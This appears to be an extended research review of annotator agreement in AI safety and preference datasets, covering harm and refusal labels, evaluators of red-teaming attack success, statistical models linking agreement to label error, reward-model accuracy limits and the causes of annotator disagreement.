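Safety datasets often attach several labels to one exchange, and annotators agree on some of them much more than others. For the test set described in *WildGuard* (2024), three annotators judged 1,725 exchanges. Fleiss' kappa was 0.72 for whether the model had refused, 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful, and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful.

Refusal is probably easier to judge because it concerns what the model did, not what might happen as a result. Precise rules also help. For *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), annotators counted any usable harmful help as compliance, even if partial or accompanied by warnings, and counted nonsense as refusal. Two annotators agreed on 95% of 200 responses, with a kappa of 0.89. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three authors labelled responses to a test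 that mixes dangerous requests with similar-looking harmless ones. Each pair agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of the responses.

Annotators using a scale meant to measure harm can also disagree about whether a response is a refusal. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated responses on a five-point scale and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80. They disagreed most often about whether a response was a complete refusal or a harmless reply, the two lowest levels of the scale, neither of which is harmful.

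Responses seem harder to judge than prompts. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, four annotators reached an alpha of 0.63 on whether prompts were harmful, but average kappa on responses was 0.31. Agreement on responses was lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), and highest for physical harm and stereotyping. Whether a sympathetic answer is patronising depends on its tone and on what the reader finds demeaning.

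In *Chain of Risk* (2026), annotators rated both a model's written reasoning and its final response on a five-point scale. They gave the same rating 80.9% of the time for the reasoning and 84.3% of the time for the response. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only 80 examples.

How researchers handle disputed items can change their results. In *DisaBench*, a fifth person settled the disputes, labelling 57 responses harmful and 86 safe. Including these responses raised the overall harm rate to 23.6%, from 17.5% among the responses on which the first annotators had agreed. Discarding them would have made the models appear safer. The figures imply that the first annotators had disagreed on about 27% of responses.

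*WildGuard* used a milder filter, removing an item only if all three annotators gave different answers, which was possible because they could answer "unsure". Items with a two-to-one split stayed in the test set with the majority's label, so a classifier that sides with the minority on a contested item loses as many points as one that misses an obvious case. *WildGuard* also ran GPT-4 on the test set and reviewed the items where GPT-4's answer differed from the annotators' label.

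For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators relabelled WildGuard prompts that a strong safety classifier had misclassified. Their kappa on a yes-or-no label was 0.55, the same as the original annotators' kappa on prompts. The match is probably a coincidence, since the researchers chose borderline cases and used different instructions. Even in this difficult sample, both ratings were "completely harmful" or both were "completely safe" in about 40% of pairs.

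The table brings together the studies that separate these labels or examine refusal on its own.

| Study | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WildGuard* | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Fleiss' kappa, three annotators |
| *WildGuard*, training data | 92% | 82% | 95% | GPT-4's labels against annotators' majority vote, 500 items |
| *DisaBench* | 0.63 | 0.31 | Not measured | Krippendorff's alpha for prompts, mean Cohen's kappa for responses |
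| Anyanwu and colleagues | Not measured | 0.66 to 0.98 | 1.00 | Cohen's kappa, by model and language |
| *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* | Not measured | Not measured | 0.89 | Cohen's kappa, two annotators |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | Not measured | Not measured | 89.7% to 95.3% | Agreement rate for each pair of annotators |

Anyanwu and colleagues report perfect agreement on refusals, but their annotators were confirming likely refusals that a keyword search had already flagged. The score therefore overstates how well people agree when they identify refusals without that help.

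### Other languages, crowdworkers and moderators

Annotators do not appear to agree less about harm in other languages than in English, although few studies allow a direct comparison. Anyanwu and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about harm on 4.4% of English responses, 4.7% of Nigerian Pidgin responses and 2.5% of Yoruba responses. Several models barely understood Yoruba and sometimes just repeated the prompt or a stock greeting. Such responses are easy to label harmless, so the low Yoruba figure doesn't mean that harm is clearer in Yoruba.

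Other multilingual studies compare people with a language model. *BabelSafe* (2026) had ten annotators check each item against a written safety rule, in 13 language settings. Individual annotators matched the dataset's machine-generated label on 88.1% of the original prompts but 72.6% of responses. The majority vote matched it on 82.7% of responses. If each annotator had differed from the machine label independently, the majority would have matched it about 89% of the time. The mismatches were therefore concentrated on particular responses, which were either contested or wrongly labelled by the machine.

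*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, reports a kappa of 0.63 across languages. This measures how well GPT-4o agreed with 18 bilingual annotators, not how well the annotators agreed with each other.

Working conditions may matter more than language. *MetaHarm* (2025) had crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge whether YouTube videos were harmful. The study accepted only workers with strong approval records and tested them with filter questions, yet their alpha was just 0.21, lower than for the study's domain experts or for GPT-4 Turbo. The median worker spent about 18 minutes on 25 videos, or 44 seconds each, and earned $2.

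Moderators make decisions similar to those of annotators, but with more experience and more knowledge of the rules. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) examined five years of logs from volunteer moderators in 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one in seven cases. Almost half of these disputes involved an automated decision, so not all were between people. The other 86% of cases may include silent disagreements between moderators, because the logs record actions, and a dispute should appear only when someone revisits a case and decides differently.

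Professional moderators also disagree. In *ToxiSight*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had ten of them review 60,000 lines of gaming chat, and used their hesitations, revisions and disagreements to find where the content was ambiguous or the guidelines failed.

### Who decides whether an attack succeeded

Red-teaming studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful response. Automated evaluators often classify the responses as harmful or not, and different evaluators can give different rates for the same responses.

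*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the evaluator. Thirteen papers used human annotation, 39 used a safety classifier, and 35 used a language model as a judge, often in combination with other methods.

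The team then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 responses, which came from one attack on two Llama models. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and counted 48 successful attacks, or 4.6%. The success rates from the automated evaluators ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model.

All eight evaluators agreed on 89% of the sample, rejecting 918 responses and accepting 10. But the remaining 112 responses contained 39 of the 48 successes that the researcher had identified. The least accurate evaluator, OpenAI's moderation tool, missed 35 successes and flagged 45 other responses, but it still matched the researcher's labels 92% of the time. Its kappa was 0.21, while AC1 calculated from the same counts would be 0.91.

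Some of these differences came from mistakes. The moderation tool read only the response and sometimes flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Other differences came from how evaluators defined harm. Some counted any response that wasn't a refusal as harmful, while others looked for content that could plausibly hurt someone. When one model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two evaluators flagged it as violent and two others treated it as parody.

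The cutoff on a rating scale also affected the success rate. When one judge rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% if only a 5 did. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10 but scored most responses at the two ends, so changing its cutoff moved the rate only between 5.6% and 6.2%.

These choices can reverse a comparison between models. The researcher's labels showed little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3, with success rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. OpenAI's tool rated Llama 3 as clearly more vulnerable, with 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9%, but that gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one person labelled the responses, and a second might have judged some of them differently, so Wan and colleagues treat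 those labels as a reference point, not as the truth.

Large differences depended less on the choice of evaluator. All eight evaluators rated a second attack as far more effective than the first, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three automated judges. Their pairwise kappas were only 0.47 to 0.66, but their averages over many responses generally showed the same trends.

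## What does an agreement rate reveal about errors?

Estimating an error rate from an agreement rate requires an assumption about why annotators disagree, and different assumptions give very different answers. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every disagreement came from a random mistake, about 16% of their labels are wrong. If no disagreement came from a mistake, there may be no errors, and people could be evenly divided over 55% of the comparisons.

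### If every disagreement is a mistake

Suppose each comparison has one correct answer, every annotator finds it with probability p, and one person's mistakes have nothing to do with another's. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, since two wrong answers to a two-way question are the same answer. The agreement rate is therefore

a = p² + (1 − p)²

and solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

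The equation has a second solution, in which annotators are wrong more often than right. An agreement rate can't rule this out, so anyone using the formula has to assume that annotators do better than chance.

The flip rate, ε = 1 − p, is the probability that a label is wrong. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, so 2a − 1 is 0.452, its square root is 0.672, p is 0.836 and ε is 16.4%. The flip rate is well below the 27.4% disagreement rate because two annotators disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The held-out annotators agreed 77.3% of the time, which gives a flip rate of 13.1%.

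Anthropic's 63% gives 24.5%, but that figure compares annotators with researchers, so the calculation assumes that both groups make mistakes equally often. If annotators are right with probability p and researchers with probability q, the relationship is

2a − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If the researchers were always right (q = 1), the annotators were wrong 37% of the time. If the researchers were right 90% of the time, the annotators were wrong 34% of the time. The equation is symmetric, so the agreement rate would be the same if the annotators made no mistakes and the researchers were wrong 37% of the time. That is unlikely, but the annotators were judging replies in their own conversations, so the researchers' labels are not obviously the correct ones.

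The formula also assumes that all comparisons are equally hard and all annotators equally good. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best annotators on the easiest. These rates imply flip rates of 22.6% and 8.2%, which average 15.4%. A dataset split evenly between these two groups would show 75% agreement, which the formula converts to a flip rate of 14.6%. Ignoring differences in difficulty therefore makes the estimate too low, though only slightly in this case.

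An agreement rate can be used to estimate random errors, but it misses systematic errors that annotators share. If every annotator always picks the longer response, and the longer response is worse in a fifth of the comparisons, agreement is 100% even though 20% of the labels are wrong. A formula that estimates the flip rate from agreement would give zero.

### If nobody makes a mistake

Now suppose that annotators never slip. On a share c of the comparisons, people divide evenly because they want different things from a response. On the rest, everyone makes the same choice. Two annotators agree on all the uncontested items and, by chance, on half of the contested ones:

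a = (1 − c) + c/2 = 1 − c/2

An agreement rate of 72.6% then means that 55% of comparisons are contested.

| Agreement rate | Flip rate, if all disagreements are independent mistakes | Contested share, if there are no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 63% (Anthropic, researcher and annotator) | 24.5% | 74% |
| 72.6% (InstructGPT, training annotators) | 16.4% | 55% |
| 77.3% (InstructGPT, held-out annotators) | 13.1% | 45% |

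Stiennon and colleagues include one comparison that looks like an evenly split item. In the Reddit post being summarized, a woman is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Summary A mentions both the dress and her trouble with the bridal party, but wrongly says she is unsure whether to try dresses on. Summary B is accurate, but covers only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. Their instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, but set no strict rules for trading one against the other. The researchers picked this example from ten disputed comparisons to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how common such items are.

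Annotators can also split evenly without any conflict of values. If the disputed comparisons have correct answers but are so hard that annotators guess, half of those guesses are wrong. At 72.6% agreement, 27.4% of all labels would then be errors. The same agreement rate is therefore compatible with an error rate of 0%, 16.4%, or 27.4%, even before allowing for mistakes that annotators share.

### What extra labels would show

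Two labels per comparison yield only an agreement rate. Both models can fit any rate from 50% to 100%, so the rate is not evidence for one over the other.

A third label doesn't help distinguish the two models. Let x be the share of people who would choose response A. Two annotators disagree with probability 2x(1 − x), and three annotators split two to one with probability 3x(1 − x). The second probability is always 1.5 times the first, however x varies between comparisons. If pairs disagree 27.4% of the time, both models predict a two-to-one split on 41.1% of comparisons.

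Four labels per item can distinguish the models, because the probability of a two-to-two split is 6x²(1 − x)², which is not a fixed multiple of the disagreement rate. The table shows what each model predicts when a is 72.6%.

| Four labels on one comparison | Independent mistakes | Even splits |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 49% | 52% |
| Three against one | 40% | 27% |
| Two against two | 11% | 21% |

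Four labels on each of about 200 comparisons would usually be enough to tell these two predictions apart. Real data could fall between them if annotators split evenly on some comparisons and make only occasional mistakes on others.

The pattern of splits shows how evenly people divide, but not whether they are guessing or hold firm views. Developers could check by showing annotators the same comparisons again later. Someone who guessed would repeat their answer about half the time, while someone with a firm view would nearly always repeat it. If all disagreements came from independent mistakes, annotators would match their own earlier answers just as often as they match other annotators' answers. However, high self-consistency may also occur because annotators remember their earlier answer or misunderstand the instructions in the same way both times.

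Knowing who gave each label can also reveal groups of annotators who label alike. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree with each other 87.5% of the time, as do annotators 3 and 4, while every other pair agrees 65% of the time. The average is 72.5%, almost exactly InstructGPT's figure, but independent mistakes could not produce this pattern. If mistakes were independent, 2a − 1 for a pair with agreement rate a would be the product of one number for each annotator. Multiplying the values for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 would then give the same result as multiplying those for pairs 1–3 and 2–4, but here the products are 0.56 and 0.09.

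The average agreement rate doesn't show whether annotators have split into two camps. The camps may hold different values, or they may just have learned the task from different trainers.

### What happened when three annotators voted

Majority voting is another way to test the two models. Some comparisons in the 2020 summarisation project had labels from several annotators. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

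If mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right when all three annotators are right or exactly two of them are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time across the training data, and single annotators agreed with researchers at the same rate on this subset. The simplest interpretation is that annotators and researchers were equally accurate, each being right with probability p = 0.832. The annotators' majority vote would then be right 92.5% of the time. It would match a researcher's label when both were right or both were wrong, which would happen 78% of the time (0.925 × 0.832 + 0.075 × 0.168).

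If all the disagreement came from items that split annotators evenly, majority voting would leave agreement at 72%. On those items, a majority of three would be no more likely than a single annotator to side with the researcher.

The observed 77% is much closer to the first prediction, but the paper gives no margin of error for it. Its appendix gives margins for similar tests, some of which measure how well a majority vote predicts the choice of an annotator who was not part of the vote. The margins in the table are one standard error, and the predictions are for groups of exactly three annotators, although some groups may have been larger.

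| Summaries compared | Whose choice | Match with one annotator | Match with the majority | Predicted by independent mistakes | Predicted by even splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the training data | Researcher | 72% | 77% | 78% | 72% |
| Small supervised model | Researcher | 77.7% ± 2.1 | 84.4% ± 3.3 | 86% | 78% |
| Small supervised model | Another annotator | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 74.4% ± 2.0 | 74% | 69% |
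| Large supervised model | Another annotator | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 73.1% ± 2.9 | 77% | 71% |
| Large model after reinforcement learning | Another annotator | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 66.0% ± 7.6 | 65% | 60% |

The majority did better in all five tests, but the tests probably share annotators and some comparisons, so they are not five separate confirmations. The third row is the most informative because its margins are fairly small, it doesn't depend on the researchers' judgement, and its result fits independent mistakes much better than even splits. The fourth row fits either model, and the last is too imprecise to be very useful.

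These results make it unlikely that all the disagreement in this project came from comparisons that split the annotators evenly. On many comparisons, clearly more than half of the annotators must have preferred the same summary.

But the minority may sincerely have had a different preference. Suppose that on every comparison 83% of people sincerely prefer one summary and 17% the other. The calculation is the same as before, and a majority of three again matches a randomly chosen person 78% of the time. Voting can distinguish lopsided disagreement from an even split, but it can't show whether the minority made a mistake or held a different view.

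The independent-mistakes model doesn't fit all the figures either. Annotators agreed with each other on 68.6% of comparisons of the small model's summaries, which would mean each was right 80.5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. Researchers agreed with annotators 77.7% of the time, so they would have to be right about 95% of the time and agree with each other on 91% of comparisons. They actually agreed on 73% (± 4) for the small model's summaries. The gap may arise because the rates come from different sets of comparisons, or because individual researchers had their own standards.

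The setting also favoured voting, because OpenAI had trained the annotators to apply the researchers' standard and researcher–annotator agreement was calculated without ties. Stiennon and colleagues say researcher labels are probably not an appropriate gold standard for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. Voting may help less with safety labels. In *BabelSafe*, the majority vote of ten annotators matched the dataset's label for a response less often than it would have if their mistakes were independent.

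### How accurate can a reward model be?

A reward model's accuracy measures how often it matches individual annotators' choices. Because annotators disagree, even a perfect model of people's preferences would score below 100%. A model scores highest by favouring the response that most people prefer.

The agreement rate puts limits on how well this strategy can do. If there are no mistakes and some items split evenly, the model matches the annotator on every uncontested item and half of the contested ones, so its accuracy is 1 − c/2, which equals a. If all disagreements are independent mistakes, its accuracy is p. For any other mixture, the highest possible accuracy lies in between:

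a ≤ highest possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

To see why, let m be the majority's lead on a comparison, so m is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone agrees. The best model's accuracy is the average of (1 + m)/2, and the agreement rate is the average of (1 + m²)/2. Because m is never more than 1, the average of m² cannot exceed the average of m, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit follows because the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares.

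For InstructGPT, the highest possible accuracy is between 72.6% and 83.6%. Its reward models reached 72.4% on annotators whose labels they had trained on and 69.6% on the others. The first figure could be almost the highest possible, or 11 points below it. The second is at least 3 points below it, if the test comparisons were as hard as those used to measure the agreement rate.

Ouyang and colleagues do not say which comparisons they used to calculate agreement, so the rate may include many that were easy to predict. Their reward-model data came from rankings, and in a ranking of nine responses only eight of the 36 pairs are between neighbours. The other 28 should generally be easier to predict. Pairs from one ranking are also not independent, so they provide much less evidence than 36 separate judgements.

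The summarisation project better shows how much a reward model could have improved. On the small supervised model's summaries, the highest possible accuracy under the formula is between 68.6% and 80.5%. Since a majority of annotators predicted another annotator's choice 74.4% of the time, the true limit is probably at least that high. The larger of the project's two main reward models scored 70.8% (± 1.8). It predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a single colleague could, but probably less well than a group.

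The limit also varies between pairs of responses. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that Meta's safety reward model was right 94.3% of the time when the annotator called the chosen response significantly better, but only 55.3% of the time when the annotator called it negligibly better or was unsure.

If people are almost evenly divided on these pairs, no model could do much better than 55.3% accuracy. Meta did not publish agreement rates for each level of preference, so it is unclear how much of the fall in accuracy comes from divided annotators and how much from a reward model that misses small differences people can see.

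Overall accuracy, like agreement, therefore depends on the mix of pairs. The same reward model would score 74.8% on equal numbers of the strongest and weakest preferences, but 63.1% if the weakest outnumbered the strongest four to one. Comparing the overall accuracy of InstructGPT's and Llama 2's reward models gives little evidence of which are better.

### Noise estimates from a detector

Some researchers estimate label noise without a second annotator. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, an open-source tool that flags suspicious labels. It flagged 39.0% of samples in Anthropic's helpful and harmless data and 47.8% in SHP, another human preference dataset, but only 3.6% in HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings from Nvidia.

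Cleanlab uses a classifier trained to predict a dataset's labels. It flags an item when the classifier is confident enough in a label other than the recorded one. A flag therefore means that the recorded label is surprising given the patterns the classifier learned from the rest of the data, but no person has checked whether the label is wrong.

The 39.0% for Anthropic's data is close to the 37% error rate that follows from treating researchers as always right, but the two numbers measure different things. Pan and colleagues model ratings of single responses, while Anthropic's annotators compared pairs of responses. The paper doesn't explain how the team converted these comparisons or which classifier it used with Cleanlab. It lists 321,600 samples, about twice the number of comparisons in the dataset, which suggests that the team split each pair and labelled one response good and the other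 bad.

If so, many flags would appear even if every comparison were correct, because a good response can lose to a better one and a poor response can beat a worse one. Suppose response quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the pairs are random, and the better response always wins. A response of quality 0.7 then wins 70% of the time. The best possible classifier predicts a win for anything above 0.5, so it would contradict 25% of the labels even though all of them are correct.

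The low figure for HelpSteer needs similar caution. Its annotators rated each response separately, so the labels don't depend on what else the annotator saw. But a classifier also learns the annotators' systematic errors. If the annotators consistently rated long responses too highly, the classifier would too, and Cleanlab might flag the few ratings that were right. It could also flag sincere minority opinions, because these differ from the usual pattern.

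Pan and colleagues nevertheless treat the labels in HelpSteer and two other datasets as reliable because of the low rates. In their experiments, they add artificial errors to the training labels and treat the original test labels as correct. They do not report having people relabel a sample of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the original labels. That check would show how often flagged labels are wrong and how many mistakes the detector misses.

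## Why do annotators disagree?

Researchers have studied why annotators disagree by reading disputed comparisons, comparing groups of annotators, and asking the same people twice, because agreement rates and automatic detectors don't show the reasons. The disputed comparisons suggest that most disagreements are about taste, such as how long an answer should be. Some of this apparent taste seems to be unstable, because annotators often contradict themselves when asked again.

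### Slips and inattention

Some annotators barely read what they label. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety labels on conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. In one part, DICES-350, 123 annotators in the US labelled the same 350 conversations. The researchers looked for annotators who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, and removed 19 of the 123. They also removed 13 of the 173 annotators from a larger set, DICES-990. Such checks catch annotators who are careless throughout, but not those who usually read closely and occasionally slip.

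Occasional slips can add up. For each DICES-350 conversation, annotators answered 16 detailed safety questions, and a single "yes" made their overall label unsafe. If an annotator wrongly answered "yes" 1% of the time, and these slips were independent, they would mark about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Preference ratings also contain mistakes. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examines PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. One annotator gave 91 to a response that only repeated the user's words, and gave the identical response 50 another time. When giving the 91, the annotator most likely hadn't read the response or had misunderstood the task.

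In the smaller DICES set, the 104 annotators who remained after careless ones were removed still disagreed widely. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes, poor task design and poor items.

### Unclear prompts and differences of taste

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, read disputed comparisons and sorted them by apparent cause. They used two datasets of requests, mostly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators gave a preference for each pair. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher-rated response as the preferred one.

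A pair counts as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, annotators disputed 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They disagreed strongly in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, with one annotator judging the first response significantly better and another judging the second significantly better.

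The team developed ten categories of reasons for disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Three team members then independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, and could assign more than one reason to a pair. Their kappa for choosing exactly the same set of reasons was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so even the people who developed the categories often differed about why annotators had disagreed.

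| Class | Category | Share of MultiPref disputes | Share of HelpSteer2 disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
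| | Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% because a dispute can have more than one cause, so adding the categories in a class would overstate its total. Response style played a part in 38% to 82% of the disputes in MultiPref and at least 44% in HelpSteer2. Refusals played a part in 20% to 45% in MultiPref but only 4% to 8% in HelpSteer2. The samples are small, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

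Annotators can disagree because the prompt is unclear. In one HelpSteer2 example, the user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the model as a robust, scalable server, while the other showed a command prompt ready for input. Which is better depends on what the user meant by "pretend".

Other disagreements would remain even if the prompt were clearer. When a MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. Another user asked for a recipe for refried beans in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and annotators split over two nonsense poems.

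Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes, not annotators' errors, cause most disagreements, and that over 75% involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or an unclear prompt. The examples make this plausible, but the method can't establish it, because the coders inferred causes from the responses and examined only disputed pairs. Pairs on which everyone agreed may differ in length and format just as often, in which case verbosity would not explain the disagreements.

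The categories also don't cover accidental mistakes by annotators. If someone clicked the wrong button on a pair that differed in length, the coders would probably have attributed the disagreement to verbosity. The "errors" class covers faults in the responses, such as a false claim about an algorithm. Annotators could disagree over such a claim because one of them missed it, which is a mistake, or because one noticed it and judged it minor. The 14% and 24% in the table are therefore not estimates of how often annotators were wrong.

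### Refusals and differences of values

Annotators often disagree about refusals because they differ in how much risk they will accept for a useful answer. In MultiPref, one user asked what concepts the model would put into a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response was an apologetic refusal, and the other described the question as fascinating and the game as requiring a deep understanding of politics, sociology and psychology.

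An annotator who reads this as a request for fiction has little reason to prefer the refusal, which gives the user nothing. One who worries that the game is a pretext may think the refusal is safer. Both could have read the prompt and responses carefully, so more care wouldn't make them agree. A safety policy with a clear rule on fictional violence might, but the rule would have to favor one of their views.

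Annotators also disagree about how to refuse. In another MultiPref example, the user asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and told the user that the assumption was wrong. Cases where both responses were refusals made up 20% of the MultiPref sample and none of the HelpSteer2 sample, probably in large part because MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

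Aroyo and colleagues designed DICES to test whether disagreements about safety follow demographic lines. Most safety datasets have three to five labels per conversation, too few to compare groups. DICES-990 has 60 to 70 per conversation, from annotators in the US and India, and DICES-350 has more than 100. For DICES-350, the team aimed for equal numbers of annotators in every combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, but nearly half of the annotators it kept were from Generation Z.

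*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, reuses the larger set and includes a sample conversation. A user says they are fine, and the chatbot replies that it is glad, then adds that the user doesn't have to talk to it. Annotators must decide whether the last remark is unsafe for any reason. It could seem considerate or dismissive of someone in distress.

In DICES-350, some ethnic groups agreed among themselves more than others, but the ranking depends on the measure. On a measure of inter-rater reliability, Latino annotators agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. When agreement is measured as the share of annotators who chose their group's most popular answer, White annotators agreed significantly more than other groups, and multiracial annotators significantly less. These groups were small, with 22 Latino, 25 White and 13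 multiracial annotators.

Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits influence safety judgements more than others, but they do not report how much of the variation these traits explain. Even a clear difference between groups can explain very little of the disagreement. If 40% of one group and 26% of another called a conversation unsafe, two people from different groups would disagree 45% of the time, and two people from the same group would disagree 43% of the time on average.

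In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) tested whether race, gender, age, education, income, politics, religion and some psychological traits predicted whose ratings varied most within one kind of harm. These traits explained little or nothing. The analysis does not show whether the traits influence how harmful people think a prompt is, so the question from DICES remains open.

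### Unclear instructions

Annotators can share the same values and still disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. If a user describes a painful break-up, the first annotator may choose the response with the most facts about grief and the second may choose the most sympathetic one, even if both agree that the sympathetic response would comfort the user more.

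Asking these annotators again would not reveal the problem, because each would interpret the criteria as before and give the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria, and testing statistically whether a question works differently in different groups. Longer definitions may not be enough, because a phrase such as "assists the user" is also open to interpretation.

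DICES shows how much the standards of experts and annotators can differ. Experts who write safety guidelines for annotators also labelled the 350 conversations. For each conversation, one expert gave a label and five others checked it. The expert label differed from the annotators' majority label on 34% of conversations. The experts said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%.

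This gap may reflect a difference in standards, if the experts applied rules that the annotators didn't know or didn't accept, or a systematic error, if the experts recognised harms that most annotators missed. The labels alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Occasional random slips are a poor explanation, because they would largely cancel out in a vote among more than 100 people.

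### The same people, asked in another way

If stable tastes or values cause most disagreement, annotators should agree with themselves much more often than with each other. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) partially tests this. In the study, 33 people on a postgraduate computer science course labelled 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, split evenly between its helpfulness and harmlessness parts. Two people labelled each pair.

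Every annotator judged the same material in two formats. In one, they rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses, chose the better one or neither, and said how much better their choice was. They completed the two formats at different times, with the items in a different order. The researchers left "quality" undefined to encourage annotators to interpret it themselves.

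| Whose choices | Same answer | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, choosing directly | 59% | 0.40 |
| Two annotators, choices inferred from their ratings | 54% | 0.38 |
| One annotator, direct choice against own ratings | 60% | 0.50 |

Developers often prefer comparing two responses to rating them one at a time because they expect more consistent data, but Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that comparisons are more consistent. Their weighted kappa treats "no preference" as a third answer, halfway between the two responses. Agreement on the numbers themselves was similar for the two methods, at 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the direction and strength of preference.

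The last row is more surprising, because an annotator's direct choice between two responses matched their own ratings only 60% of the time, about as often as two different people agreed. Self-consistency has a somewhat larger advantage when measured by kappa. Relative to chance, one person's two sets of answers differed about five sixths as much as two people's answers did.

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's full data, annotators agreed with themselves across formats slightly more than they agreed with each other within one format. They describe agreement across formats as weaker, but that is true only after they remove the items on which annotators disagreed most, which naturally raises agreement within a format.

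They mainly conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format. They called an item ambiguous if two annotators' scores were at least 3 points apart, which happened on 9.8% of items in the rating format and 13% in the comparison format. The two sets of ambiguous items overlapped by only 25%. Unrelated sets of this size would overlap by roughly 11% to 15%, so some items were harder in both formats.

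The design can't show that the format caused these changes, because annotators never repeated a task in the same format. Some of their new answers may be ordinary inconsistency. With only two annotators per item, one unusual rating can also make an item look ambiguous in one round and clear in the next. A third round that repeated one of the formats would separate the effect of format from ordinary inconsistency.

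The study also replaced the human annotators with small language models. Pairs of models usually agreed more than people did, with weighted kappas above 0.8 when the researchers inferred each model's preference from the probabilities it assigned to the responses. The items that split the models were almost never the ones that split the people. This shows that models are poor substitutes for people in finding contested items, but it doesn't show that different groups of people would disagree about different items.

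### People without a settled preference

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many respondents gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same policy question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that preference data contain such answers too, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine different people's preferences.

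Annotators' responses can be divided into four types. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no real preference but has to enter something. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording or the day. A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread response or an instruction that people understand differently. A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, even if the view is not fully settled.

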